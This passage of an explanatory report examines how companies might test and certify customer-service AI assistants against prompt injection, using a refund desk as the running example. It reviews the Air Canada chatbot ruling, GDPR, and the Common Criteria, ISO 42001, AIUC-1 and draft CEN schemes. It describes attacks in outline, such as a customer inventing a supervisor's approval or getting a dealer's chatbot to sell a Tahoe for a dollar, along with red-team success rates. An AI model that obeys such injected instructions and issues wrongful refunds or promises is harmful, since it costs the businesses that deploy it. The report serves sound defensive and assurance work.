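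British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal rejected that argument and awarded about C$650 in damages, plus interest and fees. It found that Air Canada hadn't taken reasonable care to ensure that the chatbot was accurate, and that Moffatt had reasonably relied on the answer. Other courts don't have to follow a small-claims decision, but under its reasoning, an airline that had tested hundreds of fare questions, corrected the mistakes and monitored the answers would have a better argument that it took reasonable care. The airline might still lose if the error was obvious or if the court treated the answer as a term of the contract.

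Adversarial tests would have been irrelevant in Moffatt's case because he asked an honest question. A customer who injects a new refund rule and then demands the money is in a much weaker position, because it's hard to claim reasonable reliance on a promise you tricked the assistant into making. The man who got a Chevrolet dealer's chatbot to agree to sell him a Tahoe for one dollar would probably have had this problem in court.

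The law is stricter on companies when an attacker harms another customer. Article 32 of the GDPR requires companies that handle personal data to protect it with appropriate measures, including, where appropriate, a process for regularly testing those measures. This applies to an ordinary refund assistant, however the AI Act classifies it, because the assistant can look up names, addresses and orders. Article 32 is probably the closest European law comes to requiring companies to test such an assistant against prompt injection.

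It also gives the test results weight in court. In a 2023 case about a cyberattack on Bulgaria's tax agency, the EU's Court of Justice held that a breach doesn't by itself prove that the security measures were inadequate, but that the organisation that held the data must prove they were appropriate. A retailer that had regularly attacked its own assistant through every route a customer can use could offer the results as evidence. For a failure like the one at Meta, a long record of failed injections against the model alone would prove very little, because the missing check was in the account-recovery software.

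## What existing certificates cover

If the retailer would rather not run and defend its own tests, it can look for an assistant that already has a certificate. The table compares three schemes that a supplier might mention, none of which guarantees a maximum attack success rate.

| | Common Criteria | ISO/IEC 42001 | AIUC-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | One product's security claims | How an organisation manages AI | One AI agent and the controls around it |
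| Version | The exact version evaluated | No particular product | The agent in scope, with new tests every three months |
| Attacker | Rated by skill, time and other resources | None | About 5,000 scenarios, with no stated skill or budget |
| Validity | Usually up to five years | Three years, with yearly audits | 12 months |
| Who checks | An approved laboratory | A certification body | The scheme's owner runs the tests, and an auditor reviews the controls |

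### Scoring an attack on the refund desk

The Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating the security of IT products such as smartcards, is the best precedent for certifying resistance up to a stated limit. Evaluators rate how strong an attacker the product can resist and accept that a stronger one might succeed.

Common Criteria evaluators work from a Security Target, a document that lists the product's security requirements. Each product has its own, according to atsec's *Developer intro to CC* (2024), and Secura's *Common Criteria for Software and Embedded Products* explains that whoever wants the certificate is responsible for writing this document. An assistant's supplier could therefore describe every user as trusted, which would leave dishonest customers out of the evaluation.

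Evaluators score each attack on five factors and add up the points. The next table shows how they might score an attack in which a customer gets a refund by inventing a supervisor's approval. The ranges for the first four factors come from GlobalPlatform (2026), an industry body for secure chips and devices.

| Factor | Range of points | At the refund desk | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 1 (under a week) to 19 (over six months) | One conversation | 1 |
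| Expertise | 0 (layman) to 8 (several experts) | Layman | 0 |
| Knowledge of the product | 0 (public) to 11 (critical secrets) | Published refund policy | 0 |
| Access | 0 (unlimited) to 10 (difficult) | Public chat window | 0 |
| Equipment | 0 (standard) to 9 (several custom-built devices) | A phone | 0 |

The total is 1. A product must withstand every attack that scores below 10 to get even the lowest rating, and every attack that scores below 25 to get the highest.

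A much more resistant assistant would score barely higher. In the experiments by Deep and colleagues, the assistant with security rules at both ends of its prompt held out for more than 2,700 attacks. A program that sends ten a minute would send that many in under five hours, which still counts as less than a week. If writing the program requires a proficient attacker, which adds 3 points, the total is 4. An assistant that pays the first customer who asks and one that resists thousands of attempts therefore both fail on this scale, although the difference is worth a lot of money to the retailer.

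OWASP's testing guidance is similarly strict. It advises testers to assume that attackers already know the attacks in the test set. It adds that some resistance to reworded attacks deters only people who make no effort, because tools for rewording attacks are widely available.

The scoring is also awkward for attacks that people share. Smartcard evaluators score finding an attack separately from repeating it, because repeating it can be easy once somebody has published a script. Under *Application of Attack Potential to Smartcards and Similar Devices* (Joint Interpretation Library, 2020), they then add the two scores, on the grounds that both phases make up the complete attack.

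Suppose several experts spend more than four months finding wording that fools the refund assistant. That effort scores 13 points for time and expertise on the smartcard scale. A layman who then copies the wording and gets paid the same day adds 3 points. The attack looks fairly demanding at 16 points in total, but every customer after the first only has to copy the wording, which scores 3. GlobalPlatform calls this kind of scaling catastrophic.

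An adaptation for assistants could fix some of this. The general method doesn't depend on any one technology, and specialists have adapted it to particular products, as EURO-MILS's *Addendum to CEM* does for a type of high-security system. A version for assistants would have to report separately how much effort it takes to repeat an attack, along with how often the attack works. Evaluators would also have to revise the scores fairly often. A score can fall after certification even if the product doesn't change, because public knowledge is an input to the calculation, as *The public domain* (Ruiz Gualda, 2009) points out.

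The existing method suits the retailer's payment program much better. The Security Target could claim that no request makes the program pay more than $200, and evaluators could assume from the start that the attacker controls the model. To get a larger payment, the attacker would have to find a flaw in the code or break into the payment servers, which could take experts months.

A cheaper option is to fix the evaluators' workload and skill levels in advance, as CEN's *Fixed-time cybersecurity evaluation methodology for ICT products* (2022) does. The retailer could have the assistant itself tested this way. If two skilled testers spend 20 days on it and get no wrongful refund, a buyer at least knows how much effort went into the attempt.

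### A certificate for the organisation

ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, is a standard for how organisations manage their AI systems. It requires them to set policies, assess risks, assign responsibilities and document how they will verify what they build. According to LRQA's *ISO/IEC 42001:2023 Audit process*, the company's auditors begin by reviewing the client's business context, AI policy and objectives, and the scope of its management system.

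ISO 42001 doesn't prescribe an injection test or a maximum attack success rate. ElevenLabs, which sells voice agents, lists prompt injection among the risks that the standard wasn't built to cover. A retailer could find that 12% of attacks on its assistant end in a wrongful refund, record the result, have a manager accept the loss, and keep its certificate.

The certificate covers whether a company manages its AI in an orderly way, and an honest record of a bad test result is evidence that it does. A certified company is probably more likely to retest its assistant after an update, but buyers can't infer from the certificate that the assistant resists prompt injection.

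### Quarterly tests for AI agents

AIUC-1 deals with prompt injection directly. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a startup, launched it in 2025 for AI agents, including customer-service assistants. AIUC's *Response to Consultation*, a July 2026 submission to the Financial Stability Board (an international body that monitors the financial system), reproduces the current requirements. Requirement B001 calls for an adversarial testing programme that covers prompt injection, and the accompanying controls specify tests at least every three months.

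For a refund desk, two other requirements probably matter more. D003 covers limits on tools, such as validating each call and capping transactions. D004 requires outside experts to test tool calls at least every three months. In AIUC's hypothetical example, an agent attempts an unauthorised refund. The operator would show its tool permissions, transaction limits and call records, and an independent tester would attempt actions outside the agent's authority. Human approval of sensitive calls is a supplementary control.

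This is close to the evidence needed for a bounded-loss claim, except that AIUC-1 doesn't specify the size of the cap. A shop that limits refunds to $5,000 a day and one that limits them to $130,000 could both satisfy D003.

B001 has no pass mark either, and it doesn't specify the attacker's budget or whether the attacker must adapt to earlier replies. AIUC's *ElevenLabs secures first-of-its-kind AI Agent insurance* (2026) describes more than 5,000 simulations modelled on documented failures. ElevenLabs counted 5,835 tests in 14 risk categories, an average of about 417 each. If prompt injection got an average share and every attack failed, the 95% upper limit on the success rate would be about 0.7%. At the retailer, that would allow 86 wrongful refunds a year, even if the attacks were independent and resembled those of real customers. That would be a respectable result, but AIUC's announcement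 went further, claiming that the testing "proved the robustness" of the product.

According to TecnoAndroid's *AIUC-1*, AI helps run and analyse the tests, and people make the final check. A buyer should therefore ask for the AI's error rate in judging test results.

Before receiving a certificate, suppliers can also fix the vulnerabilities that testers find. Fin, which sells a customer-service agent, describes this process in its guide *AIUC-1 Certification*. The fixes improve the product, but the buyer should also ask for the test results from before they were made.

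After certification, an accountable person at the company must approve changes such as a new model or a materially different system prompt, and the company must do its own testing. The next outside test could be three months away. If an update made the retailer's assistant fail in 12.4% of hostile conversations, as GPT-5.6 Sol did in TACT-Bench, the retailer would issue about 370 wrongful refunds, worth up to $74,400 in total, over those three months.

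The largest gap is that a certificate typically covers the supplier's product but not the retailer's own set-up. AIUC itself wants the Financial Stability Board to warn banks that a provider's certificate doesn't by itself show that a particular use is properly configured. The same limit applies to retailers.

AIUC-1 is nevertheless gaining official support. In October 2026 the AICPA, the main professional body for American accountants, joined AIUC in offering what they call the first comprehensive, independent review of business risk from AI agents (Bramwell, 2026, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*). According to The Professions Cloud's *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)* (2026), the review combines AIUC-1 with SOC 2, an accountant's report on a service company's controls. SOC 2 alone doesn't cover risks specific to agents.

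### A European standard still in draft

Providers of high-risk systems should eventually have a European standard for meeting the AI Act's security rule. The draft is prEN 18282, CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026). CEN defines direct prompt injection as crafted input "containing instructions" that an attacker gives an AI system to influence its behaviour contrary to its intended use. Input that a customer types into a chat window can fit that definition, so the draft avoids the gap in OpenAI's public definition. The draft defines indirect injection separately.

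Read literally, though, the definition excludes a customer's false claim that a parcel never arrived, because the claim contains no instruction. The FraudBench results suggest this would be a serious omission.

The draft has clauses on when to retest, what to assume about attackers' knowledge, and acceptance criteria. A claim that attacks succeed below a stated rate needs all three. CEN offers no guarantee against all possible attacks. If a technique isn't reasonably attainable, a provider may use another measure and justify it in the technical documentation. This leaves much to the provider's judgement.

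The Danish consultation ran until 30 July 2026, according to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* (2026). A formal vote comes later, and the European Commission must harmonise the published standard before companies can use it to show that they comply with the Act. For now, a supplier who advertises compliance with prEN 18282 means a draft that may change. The draft can also apply to systems that aren't high-risk, so the retailer could follow it voluntarily.

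A second European standard, ETSI EN 304 223, is already final and sets baseline security requirements for AI systems. Help Net Security's *A new European standard outlines security requirements for AI* lists indirect prompt injection among the risks the standard addresses.

### Government institutes

Governments have done more to develop tests than to certify products. NIST's AI risk-management framework is guidance with no direct route to certification. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and Britain's AI Security Institute mostly test large developers' models.

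The testing methods of the US AI Safety Institute, CAISI's predecessor, and its British counterpart are still useful to a certifier. In early 2025 the two institutes tested an agent running on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The strongest attack written for the exercise succeeded 81% of the time, compared with 11% for the strongest existing attack. Trying each attack 25 times instead of once raised the average success rate from 57% to 80%.

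Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) has focused more on finished applications. It ran a pilot in 2025 that paired companies using AI with specialist testers, and drew up a starter kit for testing applications built on language models. The kit includes adversarial prompts. None of the three institutes seems to certify that an assistant resists prompt injection.

### What buyers and insurers gain

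The strongest argument for certificates is that they set a minimum standard. A small shop can't question every supplier about its security, but it can ask for a report. In Zeltser's *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, a security executive criticizes the scheme's structure but still advises buyers to treat an AIUC-1 report as useful evidence that somebody tested agent-specific controls. A certified supplier should also have logs, a plan for failures and a person responsible for changes, which many suppliers might otherwise put off.

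Certificates are less useful for comparing two assistants. AIUC updates its standard every quarter, so products certified in January and October may have undergone different tests. The full reports may be more useful, because ElevenLabs says the process produces pass and fail rates for each category of risk. A buyer can compare those rates if the attacks and the number of tries were the same.

Insurance gives suppliers another reason to get certified. AIUC's Rajiv Dattani and David Meyer discussed on the podcast Security & GRC Decoded why insurers are starting to exclude AI risks and can no longer price them from records of past losses. Test results give insurers another basis for pricing. In February 2026 ElevenLabs became the first company with a policy based on AIUC-1, which covers risks such as an agent giving a customer incorrect information. AIUC's chief executive, Rune Kvist, told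 Fortune (2025) that insurance could push companies towards safer practices where regulation is hard to get right and voluntary commitments are weakening.

A retailer with a 1% attack success rate would expect to lose at most $24,000 a year, so an insurer covering 100 such retailers might plan for $2.4 million. But suppose they all use the same model, and a new attack that works half the time spreads among hostile customers for a month. Each retailer could lose $100,000, and the insurer would owe $10 million. The insurer couldn't have foreseen this from the certificates, since every assistant had passed the same tests. AIUC itself cautions that relying on a few testing methods can create "correlated false confidence". A sensible insurer would want a payment cap enforced in code as well as the test results.

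### Who pays the tester

AIUC writes the standard, runs the technical tests, issues the certificate and sells the insurance that the certificate makes possible. The supplier decides which agent to certify and chooses the auditor. Schellman (2026), the first authorised auditor, collects evidence and writes reports. AIUC's own staff help the supplier find gaps before the assessment.

Zeltser cites Zack Korman's argument that this arrangement creates conflicts of interest at every step, and compares it to credit-rating agencies taking fees from the companies they rated before the 2008 financial crisis. AIUC's founders reply that losses on certified agents would hurt their own insurance business. That reply is weaker if other companies pay the claims. In its announcement about ElevenLabs, AIUC says "leading insurers" offer the policy, so they presumably bear at least some of the losses. Those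 insurers can stop offering cover if certified agents keep failing, but that would put pressure on AIUC more slowly than having to pay the claims itself.

LawAI's *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* raises the same objection to letting developers of the most advanced AI choose their safety auditors. It proposes compulsory liability insurance, so that insurers have their own money at stake in the assessment. For a refund desk, a simpler remedy is for the retailer to hire the testers itself. The retailer loses money on fraudulent refunds, so it has good reason to want the failures found.

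False assurance comes partly from how people describe certificates. When the audit-software company Fieldguide (2026) announced its certification in May, Dattani said that auditors could now "confidently certify AI agents are safe to deploy". In July, AIUC told the Financial Stability Board that certification shouldn't imply a guarantee of safety. The July statement is the accurate one, but a shop choosing an assistant is more likely to read the May press release. OWASP recommends that testers list the threats they didn't test, and putting that list on the certificate would make the May claim harder to believe.
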